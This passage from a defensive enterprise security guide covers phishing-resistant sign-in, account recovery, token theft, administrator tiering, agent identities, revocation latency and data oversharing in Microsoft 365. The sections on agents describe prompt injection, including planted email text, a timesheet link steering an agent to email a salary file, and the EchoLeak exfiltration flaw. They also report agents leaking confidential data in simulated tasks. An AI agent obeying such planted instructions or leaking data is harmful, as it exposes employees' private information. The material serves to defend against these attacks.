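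A less obvious fallback is device code sign-in, which exists for equipment without a convenient keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The screen displays a short code, which the user enters on the genuine sign-in page from a phone or laptop. An attacker can start this process on their own computer and send Dana the code, perhaps in a fake meeting invitation. She enters it on the real site, where her passkey works because the address is correct, and the sign-in system issues the token to the attacker's computer. SpyCloud, which sells services based on recovered stolen credentials, warns that hardware keys and passkeys don't prevent this attack. According to Microsoft's 2025 edition, both criminals and state-backed groups had adopted this technique by mid-2025. A company can remove most of the risk by blocking device code sign-in for everyone except the few accounts that run such equipment.

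**Account recovery.** Every company needs a way to restore access for employees who lose their phones, and SecurityBuzz considers this recovery process part of authentication. An attacker who convinces the help desk that an employee has lost their phone can get a new sign-in method for that account, even if the old one was secure. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft reported that ransomware groups increasingly used phone calls and technical-support scams to obtain or reset credentials.

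Help-desk staff should not accept a birth date or employee number as proof of identity, since both leak easily. Calling the employee back on the number on file is better, but it fails if an attacker has persuaded the phone company to transfer that number to another SIM card. Octo Tempest, which Microsoft called the most sophisticated ransomware actor in its 2025 report, uses this method. It is safer for staff to confirm the request with the employee's manager, using contact details from the company directory, and then issue a one-time pass that expires within the hour. For an administrator's account, a second administrator should check the person's identity face to face. The cheapest protection is a spare security key, which lets someone who loses the first one sign in without calling the help desk.

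Recovery also covers who can add a sign-in method to an account that still works. An intruder with ten minutes in Dana's account could register their own passkey and return whenever they liked. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* therefore recommends pairing strict phishing-resistant MFA with "enrollment governance", or control over how people register their sign-in methods. The system should require an existing passkey before it accepts a new one, and alert the owner whenever someone adds one.

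Some attackers pose as the help desk. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft described groups that contacted employees on Teams, its workplace chat service, and persuaded them to share control of their computers through Quick Assist, which is built into Windows. Because the employee has already signed in, a stronger sign-in method does little to stop the attacker. Companies can restrict chat messages from outside accounts and remove Quick Assist if their own technicians don't use it.

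**Token theft.** Passkeys protect sign-in, but not the token issued afterwards. Attackers commonly steal tokens with an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords and tokens from a computer. Lumma Stealer, a cheap rented service, accounted for 51% of Microsoft's detections among the five most common infostealers in the 2025 edition. The people who run the malware often sell what it collects to access brokers, who supply ransomware groups. According to figures Microsoft cites from the threat intelligence company Intel 471, brokers used credential-based attacks for 80% of their break-ins.

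Many systems issue a refresh token with the access token. The refresh token can last for weeks, and an app uses it to get new access tokens without asking Dana to sign in again. SpyCloud warns that a stolen refresh token still works after a password reset, so the company has to revoke it explicitly. Staff should first take the infected laptop off the network, then revoke Dana's sessions, and only then give her new credentials on a clean machine. If they start with the credentials, the malware may steal those too.

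A company can tie a token to the laptop's security chip so that a stolen copy fails on any other computer, although not every application supports this. The company can also shorten sessions and admit only devices it manages, since the malware may be on an employee's personal device, as Virtualization Review notes. Cisco Talos considers device compromise most effective where devices change quickly and MFA use is patchy, so companies in that position should begin with device management and session controls. Very short sessions can do harm, because people who have to sign in every half hour stop paying attention to what they approve.

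None of these measures stops malware that works through Dana's own browser while she is signed in. The company then has to rely on noticing unusual activity and on having limited what her account can access.

### Identity hygiene

Identity hygiene starts with unused accounts. They appeal to attackers partly because no owner is there to notice anything odd. Suppose a contractor left a company in 2023 and nobody closed the account. It still has its old password but no second factor, because the company introduced MFA a year later. An attacker who guesses the password may be prompted to set up MFA. They can then register their own phone, and the account will appear as protected in the company's statistics.

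In the 2025 edition, Microsoft recommended looking for accounts that have valid credentials but no MFA, and disabling inactive ones. A company that closes an account should remove it from every sign-in system, because someone deleted from the main directory may still have a working login on an old remote-access server. Research and academic organizations received 52% of the password-spray attempts reported in that edition, which Microsoft links to high turnover, decentralized IT and uneven use of MFA.

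Companies can tie each account to a current employee, a contractor with an end date, or a named owner. Removal from payroll is a good trigger for disabling an employee's account, since companies rarely keep paying people who have left. Staff can also disable any account that has been idle for, say, 60 days, wait a month in case someone still needs it, such as an outside auditor who signs in once a year, and then delete it.

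Old permissions are harder to clean up because the accounts that hold them, like Dana's with its leftover access to personnel records, are in daily use. The usual remedy is an access review, in which managers periodically go through a list of what each employee can open, confirming or removing each item. Many managers approve the entire list. It may have three hundred lines with names like "FIN-SHARE-07-RW", and removing the wrong one could stop someone from working, while leaving an unnecessary one causes no visible problem.

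Access reviews work better when they list only permissions that the employee has not used for several months. Setting permissions to expire on a fixed date unless someone renews them works better still. Neither method catches unnecessary access that people do use. For example, an employee who looks at old personnel files out of curiosity every few weeks will appear to need access to them.

### Tiered administration

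Tiered administration keeps administrators from using accounts that control the sign-in system to fix ordinary computers. When an administrator signs in to a computer, it may keep a password, token or other credential in memory, where malware can copy it. If that credential belongs to an account that controls the sign-in system, an attacker who has infected one laptop can gain access to the whole company's systems.

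A common design has three levels:

- **Top level:** the sign-in system, the directory of accounts, and anything that can change them.
- **Middle level:** servers and business applications, such as the payroll system.
- **Bottom level:** employees' laptops and phones.

Administrators have a separate account for each level they work on, and the company blocks each account from signing in anywhere else. They read email and browse the web with an ordinary account without administrative rights. For the top level, they also use a dedicated computer without email, since a separate account offers little protection if they type its PIN on an infected laptop.

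Suppose malware is running on Dana's laptop when a technician connects to fix her printer settings. The malware copies the technician's credential. The attacker can now reach other laptops, which is a serious problem, but the payroll server and the sign-in system will reject the account. Without tiers, the technician might have used an account that works on the laptops, the payroll server and the sign-in system.

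The design fails when something on a lower level can control something above it. Software that manages employees' laptops may also manage the top-level administrators' computers. A help-desk worker may be able to reset a top-level administrator's password. A backup server in the middle level may hold a copy of the entire directory, including the secrets in it. Each of these systems and accounts belongs in the top level, even if it was assigned to a lower one. To find such links, staff have to identify who could take over each top-level account and trace that access back through every tool involved.

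Many companies copy accounts from a directory on their own servers into the cloud, so an attacker who takes over the local directory may also gain cloud administrators' accounts. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft reported that over 40% of ransomware attacks involved both local and cloud systems, compared with less than 5% two years earlier. To keep their top-level cloud administrator accounts separate, companies can create them directly in the cloud, with no counterpart in the local directory.

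### Temporary administrator rights

Temporary elevation limits when an administrator's account has any power, in addition to the limits that tiers place on where it works. It is the main defense against the standing access that Microsoft's red team finds so useful. An administrator holds an ordinary account that is eligible for a role but does not have it. To reset a password, for example, she requests the role, gives a reason and confirms with her hardware key. For important roles, a colleague must approve the request. The system grants the role for a fixed time, logs what she does, and removes the role when the time is up.

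In a hypothetical company with 40 permanent administrators, each account is privileged for all 168 hours of the week, a total of 40 × 168 = 6,720 account-hours. If each administrator instead activates administrator rights for only two hours a week, the total falls to 40 × 2 = 80, a cut of 98.8%. An attacker who steals one of these accounts at a random moment and has to use it at once will then almost always have no special rights.

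Most attackers are willing to wait. One with malware on a single administrator's laptop can wait for the next elevated session, which on average will begin within days, and two hours is long enough for an attack that takes minutes. If an attacker had malware on all 40 laptops and no two sessions overlapped, at least one account would be elevated for 80 of the week's 168 hours, or 48% of the time. This attacker's window would therefore shrink only by about half.

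The cut also doesn't prevent misuse during a session, which would leave the total of 80 hours unchanged. A dishonest administrator can do as much harm in two hours as anyone with permanent rights, and an attacker can use the session to make their access permanent by creating a new administrator, adding a sign-in method to someone else's account, or switching off the logs.

The benefit therefore depends on the conditions attached to elevation. If the system approves every request automatically, an attacker who controls an eligible account can request the role and get it. Human approval helps if the approver knows what work to expect. An approver who receives thirty requests a day will soon approve them all without checking, so it makes sense to reserve approval for roles that can change other people's access. Narrow roles also help, because someone who needs to reset passwords does not need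 the right to create administrators.

Companies should send the logs to a system the administrators can't alter, and have someone outside the team review them. New administrators, new sign-in methods and changes to logging should trigger an immediate alert. SecurityBuzz says temporary access can limit what a stolen account can do before the company catches it, but the company still has to detect the theft.

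Some permanent access has to remain so that someone can get in and fix the problem if the approval system fails or a faulty rule locks everyone out. Many companies keep two emergency accounts for this, with hardware keys in separate safes and an alarm that goes off whenever either account is used. They should test the accounts a few times a year, because otherwise a key that has stopped working usually goes unnoticed until an emergency.

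### How to tell whether the work is done

In the 2025 edition, Microsoft recommended that boards track MFA coverage. For phishing-resistant sign-in, the natural measure is the share of sign-ins that use it. According to the newsletter TinyFish, Microsoft reached 99.6% enforcement of phishing-resistant MFA by November 2025, so very high coverage is possible even in a huge organization, at least one with Microsoft's resources. But at that rate, a company with 200,000 accounts would still have 800 without it, and the risk would depend heavily on whether those accounts belonged to interns or administrators.

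The share of sign-ins that use a strong method can also mislead because it gives more weight to people who sign in often and leaves out unused accounts, such as a forgotten contractor's, until an attacker signs in to them. And it doesn't show whether an account would accept a weaker method. An employee may use a passkey every day while her account still accepts a texted code. A more useful figure is the share of all enabled accounts that accept nothing weaker than a passkey, with a separate figure for administrators.

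Only the emergency accounts, and perhaps a few others with a written reason, should remain permanent administrators. A company can meet this target without becoming much safer, for example by making all 40 administrators eligible for elevation with automatic approval. The count may also miss people who are in effect administrators, such as anyone who can reset an administrator's password or edit the group that holds the role. The company should therefore also count everyone who could obtain top-level rights without another person's approval.

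An exception exempts accounts from a rule, perhaps because an old application can't handle passkeys. One exception can cover a group of 300 people, so the company should count exempt accounts rather than exceptions. It should also give each exception an owner, a reason and an end date. A low count can mean that staff have stopped recording exceptions, so someone should compare the list with the sign-in system's actual settings.

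All these numbers describe settings. To check whether the settings work, a tester with permission can try to sign in to an administrator's account with a password and a texted code, call the help desk claiming to have lost a phone, and copy a token from one laptop to another to see whether it still opens Dana's mailbox.

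## Controlling the accounts of applications and AI agents

Passkeys cannot protect an account that no person signs in to. A backup program, for example, cannot provide a fingerprint, and no one would be suspicious if it read thousands of files at three in the morning. Microsoft therefore applies its identity advice to software as well, and says the control plane "now spans both human and non-human identities, including applications and agents".

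An attacker who steals an application's secret can do anything the application is permitted to do, usually without a second authentication factor. Those permissions are often broad, because programmers tend to request enough to ensure that their program never stops for lack of one. *Stop Service Principal Sprawl in Entra ID with PowerShell* (Bertram, 2026) describes a common outcome in which a project has finished, but its secret still gives access to every mailbox in the company and no one is responsible for it.

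An attacker may not have to steal anything to misuse an AI agent's account. Text planted in an email can steer the agent, which lets the attacker use the agent's access and its trusted status with other systems. The logs would show a permitted account acting within its permissions.

Attackers already automate the search for application secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an AI framework for testing defenses, to search the code-hosting site GitHub for secrets. Their agents then used those secrets to operate inside victims' systems as the applications they belonged to. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links the same framework to Storm-0940, a state-backed group. The group exploited a compromise involving ConnectWise,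 a supplier of remote management software, and abused application credentials in its victims' Microsoft 365 systems. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026) reports that the campaign hit hundreds of organizations from as early as September, and that in several cases the attackers had privileged cloud access within three hours. Microsoft described both campaigns after the 2026 edition came out, so its advice isn't based on them, but they fit it well.

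### How many agents there are

The adoption figures in Microsoft's cheat sheet are less well supported than the cases. The cheat sheet reports that 88% of enterprises are experimenting with agents, but it does not name the survey behind this figure or explain what counts as an experiment.

The 2026 edition attributes the figure of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 only to "industry projections". It probably comes from a Microsoft-sponsored paper with the same number, which IDC, a market research company, published in May 2025. If so, the projection was more than a year old when the 2026 edition appeared, and Microsoft, which sells agents and the tools for managing them, had paid for it.

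Neither figure helps much with planning, because a company needs to know its own number of agents. If it has 500 and someone spends 15 minutes reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews take 500 × 4 × 0.25 = 500 hours a year, or about a quarter of one person's working time. That is manageable, but the reviewer also has to know what each agent is for. A central security team usually doesn't, which is the practical reason for giving every agent a sponsor in the department that uses it.

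### From inventory to retirement

Microsoft wants each agent to have its own identity and a named human sponsor. Combined with Microsoft's general advice on least privilege and the routine that Bertram sets out for application accounts, this yields a procedure that covers an agent's whole working life. For the agent that explains overtime costs to Dana, it might run as follows:

1. The company enters the agent in an inventory of all its applications and agents, with its purpose and the systems it uses.
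2. The sign-in system gives the agent its own account, so that it does not work under Dana's.
3. The head of payroll becomes its sponsor, who answers for what it does and decides whether the company still needs it.
4. The account gets permission to read overtime records and payroll totals, and nothing else. The permission expires after three months unless the sponsor renews it.
5. The company logs every file the agent opens and every action it takes, along with the name of the employee who asked.
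6. When the department stops using the agent, staff disable the account, withdraw its credentials and, after a waiting period, delete it.

Entra ID keeps two records for an application. The registration defines the application, and the service principal is the local account through which it works in one organization. An outside vendor's application has its registration in the vendor's directory and only a service principal in the customer's, so an inventory of the customer's registrations alone misses it. Bertram's script collects both records, then flags accounts that have no owner, too much access or no recent activity.

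Neither record exists for an agent that an employee runs on a laptop under her own account. To find such agents, the company has to look at installed software, expense claims and network traffic. It can check the finished inventory by counting the software accounts that appear in a month of sign-in logs but not in the inventory.

For the second step, Microsoft sells Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts. The newsletter *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security* reported it as generally available by June 2026. A separate account makes the agent's activity visible and lets staff shut the agent down without locking Dana out. But it doesn't reduce what the agent can reach, and may increase it. If the overtime agent can read every salary and any employee may question it, an intern can use it to learn salaries she isn't allowed to open herself.

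A safer design checks on every request that both the agent and the person asking have permission to open the file. When an agent runs overnight with nobody asking, only the agent's own permissions can be checked, so they need to be especially narrow.

Sponsors change jobs, and Bertram warns that assigning one owner to each account is not an ownership policy. Naming a deputy solves part of the problem. It also makes sense to separate the sponsor's responsibility from technical control. In Entra, an application's owner can add credentials to it, so an attacker who takes over the owner's account can add one, sign in as the application, and perhaps keep that access after the owner recovers her account. The head of payroll can be responsible for an agent without being able to add credentials to it. Anyone who can add them should sign in with a hardware key, like other administrators.

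Stored secrets are worth avoiding where the platform allows it. A managed identity is an account whose credentials the cloud platform creates and replaces, so programmers have no secret to paste into GitHub by mistake. Bertram runs the inventory script under a managed identity so that the script does not add another forgotten account.

Some applications still need a secret. Staff can replace it without interrupting the application by adding a new secret, switching the application to it, checking that everything works, and removing the old one. The old secret may already have leaked, and it keeps working until staff remove it. Staff can delete unused secrets without replacing them.

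The waiting period before deletion should be longer for an application's account than for an employee's, because an application that has been idle for eleven months may still be needed to produce the annual tax return.

### How long access outlasts the decision to end it

The 2026 edition discusses agents and revocation latency, which is the delay before withdrawn access stops working. The timeline below assumes a 60-minute token lifetime, but real lifetimes vary with the service and its settings.

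| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The sign-in system issues a token to the agent, and an attacker copies it |
| 10 | Staff notice the misuse and disable the agent's account, so the attacker can get no new tokens |
| 10 to 60 | The copied token still works at any service that checks only its signature and expiry time |
| 60 | The token expires |

The attacker may therefore keep access for 50 minutes after staff decide to end it. Many services check tokens without contacting the sign-in system. This is fast and works even when that system is down, but it means a service will accept a disabled account's token until the token expires.

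If staff had noticed the misuse at minute 50 instead, the attacker would still have lost access at minute 60. Within the life of a single token, faster detection doesn't help unless staff can also cancel the token. The worst case is longer than 50 minutes, because an attacker who has the agent's secret, and not just one token, can request a new token at minute 9 and use it until minute 69.

Stolen employee sessions can last much longer, because the attacker can keep renewing them. Microsoft saw this in a campaign by a group it calls Storm-2755, where sign-ins continued about every 30 minutes until responders revoked the stolen tokens.

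Continuously checking access can close much of the gap. Microsoft's version is called continuous access evaluation. The sign-in system notifies a service when someone disables an account or revokes its sessions. The service then rejects the token even though it has not expired. If the notice took two minutes to arrive, the attacker in the timeline would lose access at minute 12.

This works only where the service supports it, and support is less consistent for software accounts than for employees' accounts. A company's own applications may keep accepting a token until it expires. Systems with continuous checking depend less on expiry, so they can issue longer-lived tokens. A missed notice could therefore leave an attacker with more time than before.

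Some credentials bypass the sign-in system. Many storage services and databases accept their own long-lived access keys, and an attacker who has copied one can use it even after staff disable the agent's account. Staff have to replace those keys separately.

A company can measure its revocation latency with a test agent. While the agent reads harmless files from each important service, staff disable its account and time how long the reads continue. They should repeat the test with any access keys the agent uses, since a good result for tokens doesn't show how quickly keys stop working.

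### The Storm-3168 attack

In *Storm-3168* (2026), Weizman and Mudi of Microsoft described an attack in which intruders used compromised application accounts to delete a company's cloud resources. Storm-3168 is Microsoft's name for the activity it links to the JADEPUFFER extortion attack.

The intrusion took place in early June 2026 and lasted about 18 hours. According to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026), the attackers controlled two service principals in the same organization. They used one to explore the company's cloud, making more than 300 read requests over nearly 16 hours. They explored briefly with the other and later used it for 35 minutes to run more than 150 operations that destroyed resources or collected credentials.

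The deletions took about seven minutes. The attackers tried more than 100 times to delete storage accounts, which hold files and other data in Azure, and deleted most of the accounts they targeted. They also tried to delete several databases, but every attempt failed because the requests used a version of the interface that the database service did not support. The company was lucky, since the attackers could have corrected the mistake.

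Microsoft reported no ransom note and could not verify whether the attackers had taken any data, according to EconoTimes. The case is therefore better evidence about destruction than about theft or extortion.

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage most directly. Few applications need to delete storage accounts. Without that right, the second service principal's attempts to delete them during the seven minutes could have failed, although it might still have overwritten any files it was allowed to change. An application that does need to delete things, such as one that removes old test systems, can hold the right for those systems alone.

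The 16 hours of exploration were the company's best chance to intervene. The first service principal averaged about one read every three minutes, which is easy to overlook in a busy cloud. But an alert for an application that suddenly starts listing unfamiliar machines could have given staff time to disable both accounts, even if revocation took an hour to take effect. Once the deletions had begun, a 50-minute delay would have been about seven times as long as the attackers needed. The attackers were also collecting credentials, so staff would then have had to replace every secret that either account could read.

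LaPorte (2026) argues in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem* that least privilege determines how far a stolen account can reach, but preventing destruction within that reach requires independent safeguards. These could include backups under a separate account or a waiting period before a deletion becomes final. A lock against deletion qualifies only if the application's own account cannot remove it. The attackers in the Storm-3168 case also targeted recovery protection locks.

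Microsoft (2026) reported in May that a group called Storm-2949 had tried to add credentials to a compromised service principal, which would have let the group return without the employee accounts it had stolen. The attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions. The group then continued searching for other applications and took over three more employees' accounts by deception, so narrow permissions blocked one way of keeping access but did not end the intrusion.

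### Attacks that begin with text

Abuse of identities and credentials was the smallest of the four techniques named in Microsoft's cheat sheet, which together made up roughly 90% of the recorded attack activity against AI systems in Azure. This seems at first to be a reason not to put much effort into agents' accounts. The descriptions in the last two columns are a general reading of each category.

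| Technique | Share | What the attacker does | What account controls can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious link injection | 52% | Gets a harmful link into text that an AI system reads or passes on | What an agent can do after following the link |
| Jailbreaks | 16% | Writes a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions | Which actions the model can then take |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% | Gets an agent to misuse tools it may legitimately use | Which tools and data the agent has |
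| Identity and credential abuse | 10% | Uses an account or secret without authorization | Whether the attacker gets in, and how far |

Links, jailbreaks and tool abuse make up 80%, and account controls do not prevent them. A model receives its owner's instructions and an attacker's text in much the same form, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Sign-in checks do not help, because the agent's account is valid. Permissions matter only when the model's output leads to an action.

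Someone could put a link in the comment field of a timesheet that leads Dana's overtime agent to a page with instructions to email the salary file to an outside address. If the agent's account can neither open the salary file nor send email, the attack fails even though the model tries to follow the instructions, but if the account can do both, the agent can comply without breaking any access rule.

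Limiting an agent's permissions helps less when the harm doesn't depend on its access. If the agent only repeats the link in its answer and Dana clicks on it, she has to rely on her own passkey and the protection on her laptop. A jailbreak can also get a public chatbot to write malware without any access to company data.

How much account controls help therefore depends on what the AI system can do. They add little to a chatbot that answers questions from public web pages, but they greatly limit the damage from an agent that can read mail, make payments or change settings. Microsoft's percentages do not separate these systems, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the 80% would have been harmless under tighter permissions.

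Human approval prompts were an incomplete safeguard in Microsoft's tests. If an agent does not need to make payments or delete records, the company using it should not give the agent's account permission to do so. That way, no one has to catch a bad request in time.

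## Governing the data that attackers and AI systems can reach

Narrow account permissions do little good if files are open to the whole company. Microsoft therefore advises organizations to reduce oversharing, apply access controls that reflect data sensitivity and least privilege, and govern how people and software discover, use and share data across AI, cloud and application environments.

Microsoft doesn't say in what order to do this. Its guidance for administrators supplies most of the missing detail, and together they yield a procedure of seven steps:

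1. Find out what data the organization holds, where it is and who can open it.
2. Give each collection of data an owner.
3. Classify files by sensitivity and label them.
4. Remove access that people don't need.
5. Restrict what AI tools may retrieve and what they may send out.
6. Delete or archive what no one needs.
7. Repeat the checks, because employees create and share new files every day.

### How an assistant finds the payroll file

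Suppose the folder that holds Dana's salary spreadsheet is open to "Everyone except external users", a built-in Microsoft cloud group that includes all of a company's staff. An administrator added the group years ago to settle a complaint about access. Nobody noticed, because only payroll staff had a reason to browse the folder.

The company then introduces Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions from a company's own mail and files. Omar, who works in the warehouse, asks it whether his pay is typical for his job. In simplified form, the assistant does the following:

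1. It searches for files and messages that match the question, leaving out any that Omar's account can't open.
2. It finds the salary spreadsheet, which Omar's account can open.
3. It passes the relevant rows to a language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer that includes the salaries of Omar's colleagues.

The assistant checked Omar's permissions correctly, and the mistake was in the folder's access list. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes a nearly identical case involving HR documents and calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports a similar warning from security experts. Although the video was a joke, Copilot can show employees anything they already have permission to see, which may be far more than anyone intended.

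An intruder who takes over Omar's account can ask the same question and get the same answer. The company may have given Dana a hardware key because she handles salaries, but the key doesn't protect the spreadsheet if an attacker can reach it through a warehouse account with a weak password.

### How common oversharing is

Most of the measurements come from companies that sell tools for fixing the problem. The most detailed come from the data security company Varonis, which examined the systems of 1,000 organizations for its *2025 State of Data Security Report*. In 90% of the organizations, sensitive files were open to all employees through Copilot. The organizations had an average of more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to everyone.

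Inspecting real systems is better than asking managers for their impressions. But Varonis chose what to count as sensitive, and organizations that let a security company examine their files may not be typical. An organization with one exposed file also counts the same toward the 90% as one with thousands. Varonis illustrates the danger with a company whose 2,000 employees each enter 20 prompts a day, giving 200,000 weekly "chances" for exposure. That figure is the total number of prompts, most of which would have nothing to do with sensitive data.

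Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025), based on the vendor's own customers in the first half of 2025, reports that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organization and that users interacted with Copilot just over 3,000 times on average. If both figures cover the same activity, Copilot accessed roughly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, so "accessed" can hardly mean that an employee read them. More usefully, TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports from the same research that, on average, 57% of the data organizations shared with all their staff contained privileged information. In finance and healthcare, the share was closer to 70%.

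Surveys suggest that many organizations have not located and classified all their data or reviewed access permissions. According to Techzine, the security company Thales found that 34% of organizations know where all their data is and 39% can fully classify it. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, cites a study by the vendor Syskit in which only 43% of organizations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

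The exact numbers deserve little trust, but the general finding is believable. Microsoft describes the same problem, even though it has a commercial reason to play down a risk that could delay Copilot sales. It also sells tools for fixing the problem, however, so it isn't a disinterested source either.

### Finding the data and its owners

Discovery software scans an organization's storage and compares what each file contains with who can open it. The standard assessment in Purview, Microsoft's data security product, checks for sites open to the whole organization, documents without labels, and confidential files that large distribution groups can open. Microsoft recommends additional assessments of the sites that hold the most sensitive material, so that staff can address the most urgent oversharing first. For example, a salary file that 4,000 people can open is more urgent than a lunch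 menu that the same people can open or a merger plan that only three directors can open.

A scanner finds only data it can connect to, so it may miss copies of the salary data in the payroll application, in another company's cloud or on Dana's laptop. Interviews help because Dana knows that she exports a new spreadsheet every month. If she saves it to an open folder, the company will have to correct the same mistake each month until it changes where she saves the file.

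The owner should be someone who understands the data. A technician can see that an outside auditor has access to the salary folder, but the head of payroll knows whether the audit is over. For sites without an active owner, Microsoft offers a policy that finds and contacts likely owners and, if nobody replies, can archive the site or make it read-only. Making a site read-only doesn't fix oversharing, since everyone who could read the salaries still can. Ke and Minasyan (2026), in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, say the policy takes about five minutes to set up and has a simulation mode, which is worth using first.

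### Labeling a million files

Before labeling a file, a person or a program has to classify it, or decide how sensitive it is. The people who write documents are often the best judges, because they know whether a list of forty names is for a staff lunch or a round of layoffs. But busy employees skip this step, and few will go back through their old files. Varonis found labeled files at only one in ten of the companies it examined. It sells automatic, continuous labeling and argues for that approach.

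Automatic classifiers look for patterns, such as bank account numbers, or for files that resemble known payroll documents. They can cover an entire archive but often miss the context. A simpler option is to set a default label by location, so that every file in the payroll library starts as confidential. This works well for folders with a single purpose but doesn't cover copies saved elsewhere. Microsoft's deployment guide recommends using both default and automatic labels and requiring a label on every new site.

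Suppose a company has one million files, 3% of them sensitive, and a good classifier that catches 95% of the sensitive files but wrongly marks 5% of the others as sensitive. The classifier would miss 1,500 sensitive files and wrongly mark 48,500 others.

| | Marked sensitive | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files | 28,500 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Other files | 48,500 | 921,500 | 970,000 |
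| Total | 77,000 | 923,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 37% of the marked files are sensitive (28,500 ÷ 77,000). The classifier is right about 95% of sensitive files and 95% of harmless ones, but there are so many more harmless files that the 5% it wrongly marks outnumber the sensitive files it correctly marks.

If the company automatically blocked sharing of every marked file, it would restrict 48,500 harmless files to protect 28,500 sensitive ones. If employees complained about one in ten of the wrong blocks and each complaint took ten minutes to resolve, the complaints would take about 800 hours in total. Some employees would avoid the delay by moving their work to personal accounts, where the company has no control.

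The company could make the classifier stricter, but every setting involves a trade-off between marking harmless files and missing sensitive ones. If the classifier wrongly marked only 0.5% of harmless files and caught 80% of sensitive ones, it would mark 28,850 files, 83% of them sensitive. But it would miss 6,000 sensitive files instead of 1,500.

Human review makes the choice easier. The company can let the classifier apply a label that only warns and logs, and block only files that a person has checked or that match a very reliable pattern. Reviewers should start with the marked files that many people can open. If 4% of the 77,000 are open to the whole company, checking those 3,080 files at a minute each would take about 51 hours. The reviewers' corrections may also reveal a common cause of false alarms, such as an invoice number that looks like a bank account number, and fixing it could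 remove thousands of them.

False alarms are a common complaint. One security leader at a financial company, quoted in Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), blamed poorly integrated tools and said there were "still a lot of false positives and alerts". The report is based on a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals.

### Correcting permissions before or after deployment

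Ke and Minasyan list common causes of oversharing in SharePoint: sites set to public, sharing links that default to everyone, use of the all-staff group, and broken permission inheritance. A file normally inherits its folder's permissions. Inheritance breaks when someone gives the file its own permissions, and tightening the folder's permissions later doesn't affect that file.

The salary spreadsheet may have several of these problems at once, so staff have to remove the all-staff group from the folder, cancel the company-wide link that a manager created, and check whether the file has separate permissions. If they fix only one, too many people may still have access to the spreadsheet.

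Microsoft also offers two controls for whole sites, which are easy to confuse:

| Control on the payroll site | Can Copilot find the spreadsheet for Omar? | Can someone using Omar's account open it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted content discovery | Generally not | Yes |
| Restricted access control | No | No |

Restricted content discovery hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search. This is useful while staff sort out the site's permissions, but it doesn't change them. Restricted access control lets only a chosen group open the site and its files, even files that someone has overshared individually. Of the two, only restricted access control keeps out an intruder who has a direct link to a file or browses to the site.

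Microsoft (2025) recommends improving permissions while rolling out an AI assistant, rather than conducting a long permissions audit first, and says that this approach has sometimes allowed full deployment within two to four weeks. Its blueprint has an optional pilot, a deployment phase and an operating phase. In the pilot, Microsoft suggests giving a small group of users access to no more than 100 popular, low-risk sites.

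Microsoft profits when companies deploy its AI assistant quickly, but part of its argument for doing so is sound. Files are overshared whether or not a company has an assistant, and an audit of every file might never end. Delaying the assistant would keep an employee from turning up a salary file with a casual question, but an intruder who took the time to search could still find it.

The best compromise is to correct permissions on the most sensitive sites before launch, hide other doubtful sites from the assistant, and repair those in order of risk after launch. Staff should lift each temporary limit only after confirming that the underlying permissions are right. These limits may become permanent, because once a site is hidden, the assistant stops giving embarrassing answers from it and staff have less reason to prioritize the repair.

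### What AI tools may retrieve and send out

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules stop software from processing or sending certain data. Under Microsoft's guidance, a company can bar Copilot from using files and emails with a particular label, or from answering prompts that contain certain kinds of sensitive information. The company can also let Copilot use sensitive data for internal answers but keep that data out of web searches.

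Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of one such rule. The tester sent a message labeled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

Customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot was using confidential emails despite the rule, and on 3 February Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The error didn't give employees access to each other's mailboxes. But people who had configured the rule correctly could not have found the fault by checking their settings, which is why companies should test these rules in several places and again after software updates.

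Limits on retrieval don't control what a tool does with data it is allowed to read. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that Cyberhaven, a data security vendor, tested five AI models, and agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks. The agents had permission to publish externally, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary assistants leak data. It suggests that a company should not rely on a model's judgment about what is confidential. An agent that reads salary data should either be unable to publish or have to send its text to a person who knows what must stay private before publishing it.

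Attackers can also make Copilot disclose data. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. An attacker could hide instructions in an ordinary email, and when the recipient asked Copilot for a summary, Copilot could send data from the recipient's files to the attacker. Tighter permissions would have reduced the data Copilot could send.

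Employees also send data out themselves. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% increase in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data to AI tools. The figure counts attempts, and it would rise with AI use even if employees became no more careless. In a survey by the vendor BlackFog, 47% of security leaders reported sensitive data exposure through AI tools (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*).

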